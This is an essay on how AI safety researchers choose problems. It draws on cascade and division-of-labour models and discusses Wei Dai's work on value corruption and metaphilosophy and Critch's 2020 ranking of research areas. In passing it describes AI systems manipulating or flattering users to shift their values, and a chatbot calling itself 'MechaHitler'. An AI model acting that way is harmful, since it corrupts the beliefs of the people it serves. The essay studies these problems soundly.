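Cascades are also easy to break, because they rest on the first few people's information, however many join later. In the model, one piece of public evidence, even if weaker than a single private hunch, can make people consult their own hunches again. If hunches are right three times in four, the chance of being in the correct cascade by the thousandth person is 81 per cent. It rises to 86 per cent if an average of one piece of public evidence comes out along the way, and to 98 per cent if an average of ten do. But when people conform to avoid penalties or because they benefit from doing what others do, conformity gets stronger as more people join. So if researchers stay with a popular problem long after good contrary evidence has appeared,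 jobs and status are a more likely explanation than a cascade.

The model partly supports Christiano's norm about sharing reasons. If researchers could see one another's hunches as well as their choices, a long enough run of contrary hunches would change what people do. But researchers would not need to give arguments for their hunches. A researcher who said "I find value corruption more worrying than most people here do, and I can't fully say why" would help whoever comes next, provided that she said it before adjusting her view to everyone else's.

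The models don't show whether researchers actually choose topics this way. Banerjee mentions academics who work on whatever is "hot", and Devenow and Welch (1996) include "what research to work on" in a list of decisions where people herd, but both offer these as illustrations and don't measure the behavior. Devenow and Welch also point out that many investors who buy the same stock may simply have received the same news. The same could be true of researchers who move to a new topic after a striking result.

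### Spreading researchers over methods

A field can divide its work badly even when all its members judge correctly. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists who want to find the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, or they can guess and build models out of toy parts. Everyone agrees, correctly, that crystallography gives any one chemist the better chance, so they all use it, and they still haven't found the structure.

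Kitcher lets the chance that a method succeeds depend on how many people use it:

> chance of success with n people = p × (1 − e^(−kn))

Here p is a method's chance of success with unlimited staff, and k measures how quickly its chance rises towards p as people join. He assumes for simplicity that the two methods can't both succeed, so their chances can be added together. Suppose there are ten chemists, with p at 0.5 for method I and 0.4 for method II, and k at 0.3 for both. If all ten use method I, the community has a 48 per cent chance of finding the structure. If five use each method, the chance is 70 per cent. Moving one of the ten from method I to method II raises the chance from 48 to 57 per cent, since the tenth person on method I was adding less than one percentage point.

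The result depends on the first people to join a method contributing the most. Kitcher also considers methods that achieve little until enough people work on them. If each method needed all ten chemists to reach its full potential, his formula for that case would give a 50 per cent chance of success with everyone on method I and 45 per cent with an even split, so a field that small should concentrate on one method.

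Kitcher separates believing a theory from pursuing it. A chemist can think that method I is more promising and still work on method II because nine colleagues are already working on method I. On this account, the field needs effort to be spread across methods, and differences of opinion are only one way to achieve that.

Ambition can also produce a good split between methods. Suppose the chemists care only about winning a prize for the discovery, and that everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. A method then becomes less attractive as more people use it. With the numbers above, six chemists settle on method I and four on method II, which gives the community a 69.7 per cent chance of success, compared with 69.9 per cent for the best possible split. When a method needs a critical mass of researchers, a chemist who switches to it alone gains nothing. Kitcher suggests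 that a laboratory director who can move several people at once may solve this problem. In AI safety, a mentor with half a dozen fellows could do the same.

The prize-seekers need to know a great deal, including how promising each method is and how many people are using it. Kitcher defends this as an ordinary idealisation. But Michael Weisberg reports, on a project page called *Division of Cognitive Labor*, that he and Ryan Muldoon slightly weakened two key assumptions in Kitcher's model and in a related one by Michael Strevens, and got qualitatively different behaviour. They doubt that these models can show that scientific rewards bring about the best division of labour. Their criticism doesn't affect the simpler point that ten people who each choose the better method can leave the group worse off than if they had split between methods, whether or not a prize would correct this.

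### Keeping an option alive long enough to test it

Kitcher's chemists know how good their methods are, but in practice researchers have to find out by trying them, and a field can abandon a good idea after one discouraging result. *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (Zollman, 2009) gives the example of stomach ulcers. Since the late nineteenth century some doctors had suspected that bacteria caused ulcers, while others had blamed acid. In 1954 a prominent gastroenterologist named Palmer reported finding no bacteria in biopsies from more than 1,000 patients, and most researchers gave up on the bacterial explanation. Palmer had used a stain that shows the relevant bacterium poorly. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall later showed that this bacterium was the main cause of ulcers, and they received the 2005 Nobel Prize for the discovery. By Zollman's count the field had lost 30 years,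 though nobody had behaved unreasonably.

Zollman models such cases as a bandit problem, named after the slot machine. A group of researchers faces two machines, one of which pays out 50 per cent of the time and the other 49.9 per cent. In each round, every researcher makes 1,000 plays on the machine she currently thinks is better, then updates her beliefs using her own results and those of the colleagues she is in touch with. Nobody learns anything about a machine that nobody plays, so if the whole group abandons the better one too early, it may never go back.

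He compared groups in which everyone sees everyone's results with groups arranged in a ring, where each person sees only two neighbours' results. The rings found the better machine more often. In a fully connected group, an unlucky run on the better machine discourages everyone at once, while in a ring it discourages at most three people and the others keep testing.

Strong priors have a similar effect. In Zollman's example, three people expect a machine to pay out half the time. After seeing 8 successes in 12 plays, the most open-minded raises their estimate to 60 per cent and the most stubborn only to 52. When Zollman made everyone stubborn enough, fully connected groups did best, because people kept testing both machines despite early bad luck and later had enough shared evidence to agree. But stubborn people in a ring often failed to agree even after 10,000 rounds, because they saw too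 little evidence to overcome their priors. Zollman concludes that a field benefits from transient diversity, which lasts long enough for people to test the options and then ends.

This result seems to support Dai, and Strevens interpreted an earlier version of it similarly. He suggested that scientists might do better by paying less attention to colleagues' beliefs if "a few authoritative pronouncements would stifle much-needed diversity". But the researchers in Zollman's simulations exchange experimental results, not opinions. A ranking of research problems is more like a pronouncement than like the results of 1,000 plays of a slot machine, so the model supports Strevens's suggestion only by analogy.

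*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) casts doubt on how often researchers do better by communicating less. Rosenstock and colleagues reran Zollman's simulations with groups of 4 to 100 people, payout rates for the better machine from 50.1 to 70 per cent, and 1 to 6,000 plays per round. Sparse communication helped only when learning was especially hard, with few researchers, small batches of data and options that were almost equally good. In many cases, even a slightly larger gap between the machines removed the advantage. When learning was easier, limiting communication just slowed researchers down. They regard such models as "how-potentially" stories, which describe something that might happen in a real community and is worth investigating. They don't think this one is a good basis for advising scientists to talk to each other less.

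### How well the models fit AI safety

AI safety meets some of the conditions in which Rosenstock and colleagues still found a benefit. A neglected problem has few researchers almost by definition, and they produce few results. It is much harder to say whether the competing options are nearly equal. They may be, if Dai was right that value corruption is about as dangerous as misalignment. But if one problem is ten times as important as the other, a slot machine that pays 50.1 per cent of the time does not represent it well.

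The larger difficulty is that Zollman's simulated researchers see their results after every round. Someone who studies value corruption can publish a good paper and still not know whether it will protect anyone's values from a future AI. She may complete a few dozen projects in her career, whereas the simulated researchers have 10,000 rounds. Kitcher similarly assumes that everyone can recognise a correct answer; otherwise no one could award the prize. The models therefore fit narrower questions better, such as which of two training methods makes a model less likely to deceive its users on a given test.

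The basic cascade model assumes that a choice is worth the same however many people have already made it, but returns in research usually diminish as more people work on a problem. A researcher who sees nine colleagues choose X therefore has evidence that X is important and also a reason to choose something else. Researchers who take this into account should herd less than the model predicts, though they can still all be wrong about which problem is bigger.

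A short deadline makes exploring harder to justify. *The communication structure of epistemic communities* (Zollman 2007) found a trade-off between a community's reliability and its speed in reaching a conclusion, and a field that expects dangerous AI within a few years may not have time for the slower, more reliable arrangement. Kitcher's formula gives a rough idea of the effect if k, the responsiveness to extra people, shrinks in proportion to the time available. If the ten chemists have a tenth of the time, k falls from 0.3 to 0.03. The best split is then nine and one instead of five and five, and it beats putting all ten on method I by only about 0.05 percentage points. So the deadline removes most of the case for spreading out, but in this version it doesn't make concentration much better either. It would if the methods needed a critical mass of researchers.

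Kitcher reaches a similar conclusion for rival theories. Dividing researchers between the theories is usually better when they are about equally likely to be true, but not if acting at once is valuable enough, or if even the true theory has little chance of overcoming its problems in the time available.

### When to act on a prior

For the student who can't explain why value corruption worries her, the cascade model offers the best argument for following her own judgement. Her hunch is information that nobody else has, and the field loses it if she copies the people before her. The argument is weaker if she picked up her hunch from other people. The 9 per cent error rate for 15 independent researchers assumes that their mistakes are unrelated, but researchers who attended the same training programme and read the same blogs tend to make the same mistakes.

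A researcher who follows the argument also accepts a slightly lower chance of being right, for the benefit of people who come later. She can avoid much of that loss by keeping what she reports separate from what she does. She could write down her own ranking before reading anyone else's, publish it with a note on how much it relies on intuition, and then choose her project by considering other people's views and how many people work on each problem.

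A researcher should not pick an unpopular problem merely because it is unpopular. *Epistemic landscapes, optimal search and the division of cognitive labor* (Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson 2015) models research as a search over unknown terrain and shows that deliberately looking for untried approaches need not be the best strategy. The paper responds to an influential model by Weisberg and Muldoon that had seemed to favour this strategy, and attributes that model's conclusion about dividing labour to errors.

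Dai asked Christiano for less than any of the models might suggest. He proposed that if even Christiano thought value corruption was too neglected, they could set aside their disagreement until Christiano thought too many people were working on the problem, "which might never actually happen".

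## Two problems called neglected in 2018, and what became of them

In December 2018, a few weeks after his exchange with Christiano, Dai published a post that described value corruption as a neglected problem. He kept calling attention to that problem for years, and to metaphilosophy, which he had been writing about since 2010. Researchers can now study some parts of value corruption experimentally, but in 2026 people were still arguing about whether metaphilosophy deserved even one full-time researcher.

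### Why researchers left value corruption alone

Dai's post separates accidental damage by a helpful AI from deliberate manipulation by somebody else's AI. When many AIs serve different owners, each owner can gain by using an AI to shift other people's values in a convenient direction, even if those people lose more than the owner gains. Dai thought attackers would have the advantage. To train an AI to manipulate people, a developer only has to check whether the targets now hold the intended values or do what the attacker wants. To train an AI to protect them, the developer has to distinguish manipulation from useful information, and it is unclear how to do that. People could refuse all outside contact, but they would then miss conversations that might improve their values.

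In the comments, Dai asked why he seemed to be the first to publicise the parallel between the failures of machine learning and those of human values. He had raised it before, less prominently, and had mostly got no response. He wondered whether safety researchers were too absorbed in narrow technical problems, afraid of bad publicity, or under pressure from badly designed institutions.

Shah answered that papers on this topic felt harder to publish. He also said that people who hope to improve safety step by step, as AI becomes more capable, can leave the problem for later. He took silence as a weak sign of agreement, because writing in public takes time and people who agree with a post usually say nothing. He guessed that most researchers would say in private that the problem was worth thinking about.

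Christiano saw little disagreement about the basic claim, but some about how important and urgent it was. He supported work on the problem but was sure he should keep working on his own, because he had built up a lot of intuition about his own problem that he couldn't easily pass on.

These answers give some support to the rival hypothesis, that jobs, publication and skills decide what people study. Difficulty in publishing and comparative advantage could have kept both men on their own topics even if nobody had ranked the problems. But leaving a problem to the future is a judgement about its urgency. Dai was also asking people who had already chosen a field, so a student who had been put off would probably not have been in the discussion. Shah, who talked to these researchers in person, could take their silence for agreement, but a newcomer who saw only an unanswered post might conclude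 that the experts had considered the problem and dismissed it.

Researchers had possible projects to work on. In reply to another of Dai's posts from about the same time, Christiano suggested studying which pressures corrupt people's values, building AIs that are better at helping people clarify what they want, and choosing safer default settings for products that could manipulate their users. He expected AI systems to do most of this work eventually, but thought a lot of damage could happen first.

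Dai's own proposal was more speculative. Nobody could have tested it in 2018, whereas a graduate student could have started on Christiano's first suggestion. Dai imagined giving an AI a final goal that refers to what a group of idealised people would decide, such as detailed computer emulations of human brains living in a safe and familiar virtual environment. At first, running the emulations would take too much computing power, so the AI would learn from real people. If those people's values became corrupted, the AI, once powerful enough, could work out its goals from the idealised group instead.

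### What experiments can measure

Dai's name for this area does not seem to have caught on, even on the forum where he published. In late 2025 the AI Alignment Forum's *Human-AI Safety* page was still a stub that listed seven posts, four of them by Dai.

A count of posts under one label misses work that goes by other names, though. Researchers now test how well AI systems persuade people and how readily they flatter their users, but would normally label this work persuasion or sycophancy. Dai's remark about attackers helps explain why this part of the problem is easier to study. An experimenter can ask people their opinions before and after a conversation with a chatbot and report the difference as a number.

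Such an experiment can show that an AI changes people's minds, but not by itself that their new opinions are worse, which is what "corruption" implies. A voter who changes her view of inheritance tax after talking to a chatbot may have been manipulated, or she may have learned something. The experimenter can check the chatbot's factual claims against the evidence, but there is no agreed standard for checking its moral claims. Dai also worried about changes over many years, as people gain powers and face choices that no one has faced before, which an hour-long experiment can't reproduce. So the research covers part of what he meant, mainly the attacker's side.

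There is little evidence that his advocacy caused this work. A company whose users complain that its chatbot flatters them has a reason to study flattery, whether or not anyone there has read his posts. In late 2025 Dai collected the problems he had tried to explain over the years and said that some had become better understood, "perhaps partly due to my efforts". When asked whether anyone outside the circle around MIRI had made progress on them, he said little came to mind, but mentioned some work on decision theory at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, and Christiano's attempts to fix weaknesses that Dai had pointed out in Christiano's own proposals. Dai thought the main weakness of his approach was that it had hardly reached anyone beyond LessWrong, the online forum where he usually writes.

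### Why Dai thinks AI needs metaphilosophy

Telling a corrupted value from an improved one requires answering a philosophical question, and Dai doubts that people or AIs can do this reliably. LessWrong's *Meta-Philosophy* page dates his first post on the subject to July 2010. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), he describes philosophy as the attempt to answer confusing questions for which people have no established method. Metaphilosophy is the study of how this reasoning works and how to do it better. A powerful AI guided by wrong philosophical ideas could waste an astronomical amount of value even while working exactly as its designers intended.

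Dai imagines someone playing a game on a very powerful future computer who discovers that the game has accidentally evolved creatures that seem sentient. May the player shut it down? Does it help to save the game first, even if the player never means to resume it? What if identical creatures are living in other copies of the game? Dai doesn't trust gut feelings here because they come from a much narrower range of situations. Never shutting anything down isn't safe either, because the game might use resources that could do far more good elsewhere.

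He suspects that AI will make such mistakes more likely by speeding up some kinds of thinking more than others. He puts this in terms of the polynomial hierarchy, which computer scientists use to classify problems by difficulty. Several approaches to alignment would mainly speed up progress that resembles solving problems low in the hierarchy, where, roughly, an answer is easy to check once somebody has found it. Philosophy may be much higher up, or people may not know how to state its questions in a suitable form. In either case, AI would speed up technology more than understanding of what to do with it.

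Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, agrees that philosophical answers generally can't be verified but gives reasons to think AI could do philosophy well anyway, without claiming it is guaranteed to. Dai has admitted that his specific arguments for expecting AI to be bad at philosophy are not very strong. He relies mostly on a prior that people should worry about the question until they have good reasons not to. He adds that people have already run into serious philosophical trouble over nuclear weapons and farmed animals, and that asking smart, honest people doesn't settle such questions, because philosophers disagree.

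### The replies to Dai's question in 2023

In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), Dai asked why "virtually nobody else" was interested in metaphilosophy. His own interests had moved from science to the philosophy of science, then to probability, decision theory and, at about 35, metaphilosophy. He estimated that at each step, 90 to 99 per cent of the people who had shared his interests dropped out. He had listened to every recent podcast on AI risk he could find, and none had mentioned the subject.

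He also described, without names, the positions of four people he knew:

- One expected the first advanced AI to gain a big lead. If it was aligned, it could soon copy human minds onto computers and leave the philosophy to them.
- Another had an unpublished idea for making AI good at philosophy and was fairly sure it would work, but was too busy to write it up.
- Another kept the subject in the back of their mind while working on other things.
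- The last thought it important and too neglected, but had a comparative advantage in getting AI to do what its operator intends.

The last of these people accepts the next-person claim for metaphilosophy and rejects the personal claim. These positions are consistent, but if everyone who understands the problem has a comparative advantage in something else, it will stay neglected even though they all agree it shouldn't.

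Connor Leahy, who was building a company at the time, gave the fullest reply, with practical reasons for not working on metaphilosophy. He expected everyone to die without rapid progress on government regulation and AI safety, so he considered metaphilosophy "important, but not (as) urgent". He saw no good institutions, norms or funding for it. He also thought it was weird, so promoting it would use up goodwill that could have helped more practical causes. *All of Connor Leahy's Comments + Replies* also includes his later answers to Dai.

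His other reasons were unrelated to deadlines. The concept seemed so broad to him that thinking hard enough about any problem led to it, and he thought there might be no correct way to do philosophy. He also thought that people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning without regular contact with reality, so he expected to learn more philosophy by building a company than by thinking alone.

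Dai asked which philosophical questions a company would help answer and who had ever succeeded in this way. Leahy said the burden of proof was on the other side, since people learn most reliably where they get fast feedback. He pointed out that even physicists need particle accelerators and space telescopes to get evidence. On urgency, Dai replied that everyone dying isn't the worst possible outcome, and that for selfish reasons he was a bit more afraid of surviving into a dystopia run by an AI aligned only in a narrow technical sense. He said the lack of institutions was also an opportunity, and asked whether talking about the subject had ever backfired on Leahy. Leahy gave no example, but said the topic would sound utterly alien to a politician worried about jobs or a housewife worried about her pension.

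Another commenter argued that one of Leahy's doubts, if correct, would make the work more pressing. If philosophical questions have no right answers, people can't leave smarter AIs to discover them, and would have to decide which ways of reasoning they endorse before handing anything over.

Leahy comes closer than anyone in the 2018 exchange to saying that urgency keeps him away from a neglected problem. He told Dai that he was deeply interested in the topic and wished he could justify working on it with him full time. But he had made that judgement himself rather than deferring to someone else's public ranking. He also had so many other objections that he might have stayed away even with decades to spare.

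Other replies suggest that people who are drawn to such questions go elsewhere. One commenter guessed that a few hundred people a year follow a path like Dai's and become graduate students in philosophy, as he had. In his account, they eventually realise that they can't answer all the questions and settle for good publications in a small area. He said he had also noticed incentives on the job market to defend one's own position dogmatically. Another commenter thought more people would join if Dai had concrete progress to show, since a new field has to look tractable as well as interesting.

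In another discussion, a researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative explained his choices to Dai. His job required research that a fair number of people found useful, and he worked much better when he had a way to approach a problem and readers who pushed back. He promised to take Dai's request for more philosophical work into account. His explanation fits the rival hypothesis well, because he respected Dai's ranking and didn't dispute it, but his employer and readers had more influence on what he wrote.

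Dai's post gives no sign that anyone had tried to fund the work on any significant scale. He considered funding a prize or a grant programme himself, but leaned against it because he didn't know how to run one, wasn't sure it would achieve anything, and feared attracting people whose thinking wasn't good enough. He also worried that promoting ideas with his own money would suggest that they couldn't attract attention on their merits. Commenters offered cheaper help. One invited him to suggest a topic for AI Safety Camp, a research programme, and another recommended regular retreats as a way to find collaborators.

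### Whether the portfolio has room for one researcher

By 2026 metaphilosophy had at least some institutional attention, though the examples here are interviews rather than research on the problem. Forethought, which researches how the transition to advanced AI could go, interviewed Dai about whether people must solve metaphilosophy before they trust AIs with questions about the long-run future. In part of another episode, Forethought discussed whether anyone could tell that an AI was superhuman at philosophy, given how hard it is to judge philosophy beyond one's own level.

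Two participants in a LessWrong exchange that year disagreed about whether anybody was working on metaphilosophy. One was wary of Dai's approach and thought philosophy should share attention with politics and with ways for people with different values to trade. The other argued that a well-rounded portfolio should include metaphilosophy, and asked whether even one full-time researcher would be too many. The sceptic accepted the idea of a portfolio but said that Forethought was already more or less doing metaphilosophy under another name, which the other participant didn't think counted.

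About 1,000 people already work on alignment and control, and nobody works on metaphilosophy. Under the logarithmic formula used earlier for alignment and value corruption, the next researcher therefore does more good on metaphilosophy if it is at least about a seven-hundredth as important. Few people who think metaphilosophy matters at all would rate it lower. This result depends on the first researcher being the most productive, which the sceptic doubted. He thought someone who set out to "solve all the problems" would achieve nothing without a much narrower question. He also worried that people might use an unsolvable problem to justify policies with very large downsides, such as a pause in AI development.

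The supporter replied that narrowing the question too early would bring back the assumptions that metaphilosophy is supposed to examine, including those behind judgements of which work is promising. This reply has some merit, but leaving the question broad makes the field hard to staff, because a funder can't easily tell a researcher who is questioning everyone's standards from one who isn't making progress.

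Even the supporter disliked the word "metaphilosophy", saying that people bring clumsy intuitions about philosophy to it and that many avoid anyone who uses it. Suggested alternatives included "rigorous epistemology" and "taking responsibility". Value corruption has less need of a single name because its parts already have ordinary ones, such as flattery and manipulation.

### Legible and illegible problems

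In November 2025 Dai published a general argument about which safety problems people should work on. He calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can see and understand it, and illegible if it is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Leaders are unlikely to deploy a very powerful AI, or allow others to, while a legible safety problem appears unsolved.
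2. They may well deploy one while an illegible problem is unsolved, because they don't know that they should wait.
3. So solving a legible problem brings deployment closer and leaves less time for the illegible ones.
4. Work on highly legible problems therefore has low or even negative expected value.
5. Work on illegible problems doesn't have this drawback, so it is worth much more if other things, such as tractability, are equal.

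He adds that making illegible problems legible may be the best work. A researcher who solves an obscure problem still has to persuade a company to use the solution, but leaders who understand the problem have a reason to wait until somebody solves it.

Suppose, for example, that researchers will solve a legible problem in ten years and an illegible one in twelve, and that leaders deploy as soon as every problem they can see is solved. The leaders then deploy in year ten, two years too early. If more people work on the legible problem and solve it in eight years, the leaders deploy four years too early. But if somebody explains the illegible problem to them in year five, they wait until year twelve, when both problems are solved.

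Now suppose that the leaders will deploy in year nine whatever happens. At the original pace, both problems will still be unsolved then. If more people work on the legible problem, only the illegible one will remain. The extra work is then clearly good, and explaining the illegible problem helps only if it attracts more researchers. The conclusion depends almost entirely on whether the deployment date is fixed.

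Several commenters disputed that premise. One pointed out that powerful people had not stopped AI development even though alignment problems were plainly unsolved. About a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI. Another commenter thought competition would make companies deploy even a system with a known 20 per cent chance of catastrophic safety problems. The contract is weak evidence about the case Dai had in mind, since an offensive chatbot is much less dangerous than a machine that could take over, and leaders may become more cautious as the stakes rise. But Dai's argument assumes that leaders will wait until most of the legible problems are solved. If they wait only for the frightening ones, his argument applies only to work on those.

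The other main objection, which Dai stated on Christiano's behalf, is that researchers may have to learn to align current models before they can align far more capable ones, which is a less legible problem. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it on the ratings, might then be worth working on for the knowledge and skills it builds. Dai would ask in return how much the harder problem depends on the easier one, and whether even less legible problems would be safer and more valuable to work on. A commenter close to Dai's view was more worried about direct harm, and gave this training method as the main example of progress on a legible problem that makes illegible ones worse.

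Some readers were suspicious of any argument that people shouldn't do something good because others will respond badly. One commenter thought the usual answer, "good things are good", deserved some weight. Dai replied that people who make AI more capable can give the same answer, since everyone eventually wants AI that is both capable and safe.

The post named no illegible problem, so many readers asked for examples. Dai then published the list of problems he had tried to explain. After a quick look, one commenter said that some were already legible and the rest were so esoteric that they could wait until after people had built an aligned AI. He wanted to see at least one problem that had started out esoteric and later gained a clear story of how it would lead to catastrophe. He argued that the longer a problem goes without such a story, the less likely it is to have one.

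Value corruption is probably the easiest of Dai's problems to explain to leaders. In 2018 he could already point to addictive social media as a mild version, and someone can describe step by step how a more persuasive system would do more harm. Metaphilosophy has no everyday version that a minister would recognise. Dai later suggested trying to convince leaders that important problems they can't see probably exist, so that they don't base decisions only on the visible ones. This would avoid having to explain every problem separately, but leaders would still be likely to ask for an example.

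### A prioritisation claim against popular work

In 2018 Dai asked Christiano not to discourage people so strongly that they wouldn't even look into a problem. Dai's own 2025 claim is much stronger than "much less urgent", because he says that another researcher on a highly legible problem may do harm. Under the usual test for a next-person claim, crowding can reduce the value of another researcher towards zero, but not below it.

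He meets some of the norms he had pressed on Christiano. He gives his reasoning, admits that dividing problems into two kinds is a simplification, and says which other things must be equal. He is also open about having had the intuition before the reasons, as Shah had in 2018. He had felt "inexplicably bad" on hearing that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining the AI company Anthropic to work on alignment, although he had often said he wanted more philosophers in the field, and he later thought of the argument as a likely explanation. But he didn't say at first which popular problems he meant, and a reader who works on a legible problem can't easily tell whether the expected value of that work is low or negative.

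At least one commenter reported a change of priorities. He wrote that the post had slightly reduced how much he cared about protecting against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from AI, a topic he had spent time on the month before. Nobody in the 2018 exchange could point to a reaction like this, but the change was slight, and he didn't say that he had dropped a project. Another commenter complained about an older warning that advancing AI capabilities is close to the worst thing one can do. He thought it had frightened people away from trying new, concrete ideas in alignment, but he didn't name anyone it had affected.

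Dai was also open to using social pressure. When someone proposed making it clear that the community frowns on people who work for AI companies, "even on alignment", he said the proposal made sense, because alignment work there is almost by definition work on legible problems. He wanted exceptions for people who could explain why their work was illegible or did good for some other reason, and for people trying to make illegible problems legible to their colleagues. Under such a norm, an employee on a safety team would have to justify her choice of topic, as someone working on value corruption might have had to in 2018.

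If researchers make a problem legible while other problems remain illegible, solving it can go from good to harmful, and Dai thinks they should then try to change direction. Grants and jobs for the problem would start to appear around the same time. If leaders came to understand value corruption well enough to wait for a solution, Dai would have to advise newcomers against solving a problem he had spent years asking them to consider. Metaphilosophy seems far from becoming that legible, and Dai has asked philosophers to explain such problems to AI researchers and decision makers rather than attack them directly, which he considers very hard.

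## Critch's 2020 ranking of research areas and the objections to it

In November 2020, Andrew Critch scored ten areas of AI research and put work that many of his readers called alignment near the bottom. He was arguing for areas he considered neglected. His argument against alignment was similar to one Dai made five years later, that work on popular safety problems can bring deployment closer. The dispute continued in 2021, when Christiano told Critch that he was coming close to discouraging people, which Dai had asked Christiano in 2018 not to do.

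Critch knew alignment research firsthand because he had been a research fellow at MIRI. By May 2020 he was a research scientist at CHAI, according to CHAI's *Andrew Critch and David Krueger publish “AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)”* (2020). The report it announces relates 29 research directions to existential risk. Critch's ranking came mostly from the two years he had spent on that report.

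### Ten areas and three scales

Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, wrote for students and established researchers who were thinking of changing fields. By existential safety he meant preventing AI from causing human extinction or anything comparably bad. He gave each area marks out of ten on three scales:

- *Helpfulness* is how much new results in the area would help with existential safety. The mark goes down if other people are likely to use the results in harmful ways.
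- *Educational value* is how much a researcher would learn about existential safety by studying the area or working in it.
- *Neglect* is how far technical progress falls short of what Critch thinks is needed. He scored it for 2015 and 2020 and forecast it for 2030.

| Area | What researchers try to do | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect 2015 | Neglect 2020 | Neglect 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
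| Interpretability | Make an AI's reasoning understandable to people | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability | Make it easier to hold people and institutions responsible for what AI does | 8 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Computational social choice | Use algorithms to make group decisions from individuals' information | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Human-robot interaction | Design how people and machines deal with each other | 6 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
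| Fairness | Make automated decisions fair by some definition | 6 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Side-effect minimisation | Stop an AI doing damage while it carries out a task | 4 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Agent foundations | Work out what an agent is and how it makes decisions | 3 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Train several AIs that interact | 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Preference learning | Learn what people want in order to guide an AI | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
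| Out-of-distribution robustness | Keep an AI reliable in unfamiliar conditions | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

Critch thought that problems tend to become more important and more neglected as they involve more people and more AI systems. His scores follow this pattern only loosely. Interpretability shares first place, although he classed it as involving one person and one AI. Multi-agent reinforcement learning is entirely about interaction but gets a 2, because it involves no people and he expected companies to use it mainly to run fleets of machines.

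Critch called the marks "entirely subjective" and said he had shown "essentially zero deference" to other researchers' judgement, which he admitted some people might find rude. Under the cascade model, that independence makes his marks more useful to readers.

A claim about where the next researcher should go depends on both helpfulness and neglect, but Critch didn't combine his scores for the two. Multiplying them gives a crude ranking. For 2020, accountability comes first with 56 and interpretability second with 48, while preference learning gets 1. With his forecasts for 2030, accountability still comes first, but interpretability drops to joint fifth. If those forecasts are right, a student who took up interpretability on his advice might find that the area already has plenty of researchers by the middle of her career.

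A single score can also combine opposing judgements. One commenter had taken the 3 for agent foundations to mean that the work was nearly useless, and was surprised to learn otherwise. Critch thought the work could be extremely helpful if researchers aimed it at the right problems, but that other people could misuse it, and these two judgements partly cancelled out in the score.

### Why alignment scored so low

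Critch used "alignment" in roughly Christiano's narrow sense, but Critch's definition also covered an AI that succeeds in doing what a person or institution wants. Christiano said he generally liked the definitions, although Critch rated alignment poorly compared with other problems.

Critch gave these areas low marks partly because companies would fund the research anyway. Advertisers need to know what people want, and technology companies can't sell products that stop working in unfamiliar conditions. This reasoning is close to the rival hypothesis that companies' needs determine what researchers study. If that hypothesis is right, someone who joins a well-funded area out of concern about extinction may change very little.

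Critch also thought that progress on alignment would do some harm by putting powerful systems into use sooner, leaving less time to negotiate treaties about them. Alignment research mostly concerned a single user with a single AI, whereas he expected the hardest risks to come from interactions among many users and many AIs. Even if everyone had a faithful AI, the economy might become too fast and complicated for people to follow. He later told Christiano that making each person more powerful doesn't automatically make society better able to survive.

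Critch thought computer scientists could help most by preparing for what he called governance demands, meaning social and political pressure on companies to make AI do or avoid certain things. For example, voters might want companies to explain how their systems reach decisions. Companies can say this is impossible if the necessary technique is ten years away, but that excuse is much weaker if the technique is one year away or already exists. He valued interpretability and fairness partly because they answered demands that people were already making, and social choice because it would answer a later one.

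Part of his confidence came from an earlier prediction. In 2011, a talk by the machine learning researcher Andrew Ng led him to conclude that deep learning would take off and create a need for alignment work, which most AI researchers thought premature. He now expected alignment to take off too and create a need for work on how AI systems fit into society. Being right once is some evidence of good judgement, but a reader can't tell how many of his other worries proved unfounded.

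### Objections to the marks

Critch listed two ways alignment might help with existential safety. It could serve as a metaphor for governing AI across the world, or people could use aligned AI to make the world safer by force, which he thought amounted to taking over the world. Christiano objected that this left out the simpler, standard case for alignment, which is that AI systems may end up trying to do things nobody wants, and developers who can control what their systems try to do are less likely to let that happen. He also argued that aligned systems might help people negotiate agreements, which would not amount to taking over the world.

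Critch and Christiano also disagreed about how companies decide when to deploy a system. Critch assumed that companies wait until a system is reliable enough, so research on reliability changes when they deploy it but not how reliable it is at that point. Christiano thought they weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed.

- If companies deploy when reliability reaches 10, the extra research moves deployment from year ten to year five, and the system is no more reliable when it arrives.
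- If they deploy when reliability and speed add up to 20, deployment moves from year ten to late in year seven, but reliability is then about 13 instead of 10.

The research loses some time in both cases, but in Christiano's it also makes the system more reliable. Critch replied that reliability matters so much in practice that he could roughly treat it as the only factor. They discussed the question again the following year without settling it, and Critch remarked that confidentiality agreements cover a lot of the relevant information about company plans.

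Shah argued that preference learning should score better even on Critch's own view, because most governance demands will be expressed in words like "fair" or "honest", which engineers can't program directly. Somebody has to turn those words into a training signal, and Shah thought much of the work Critch had listed under preference learning does this. Another commenter accepted that demands matter but doubted that they depend on new research. He had worked for a company that made medical equipment, an industry in which regulators require extensive documentation and can keep a product off the market. He said governments could impose the same rules on powerful AI without any new technique.

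Another commenter, Vanessa Kosoy, distinguished aligning one AI with one user from aligning all AI systems with society. She said that which should come first depends on how fast each would progress by default, how hard each is, whether the second requires progress on the first, and how bad the world would be if only the first succeeded. She was not convinced that aligning AI with society should be the main focus, and wanted more detailed arguments on these points.

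Christiano considered improving institutions before AI transforms them one of the most important things anyone could do, but he didn't think computer scientists were the best people to do it. To a computer scientist choosing a topic, this sounds like advice to leave the problem alone, despite the importance he gave it.

### Harm without a single culprit

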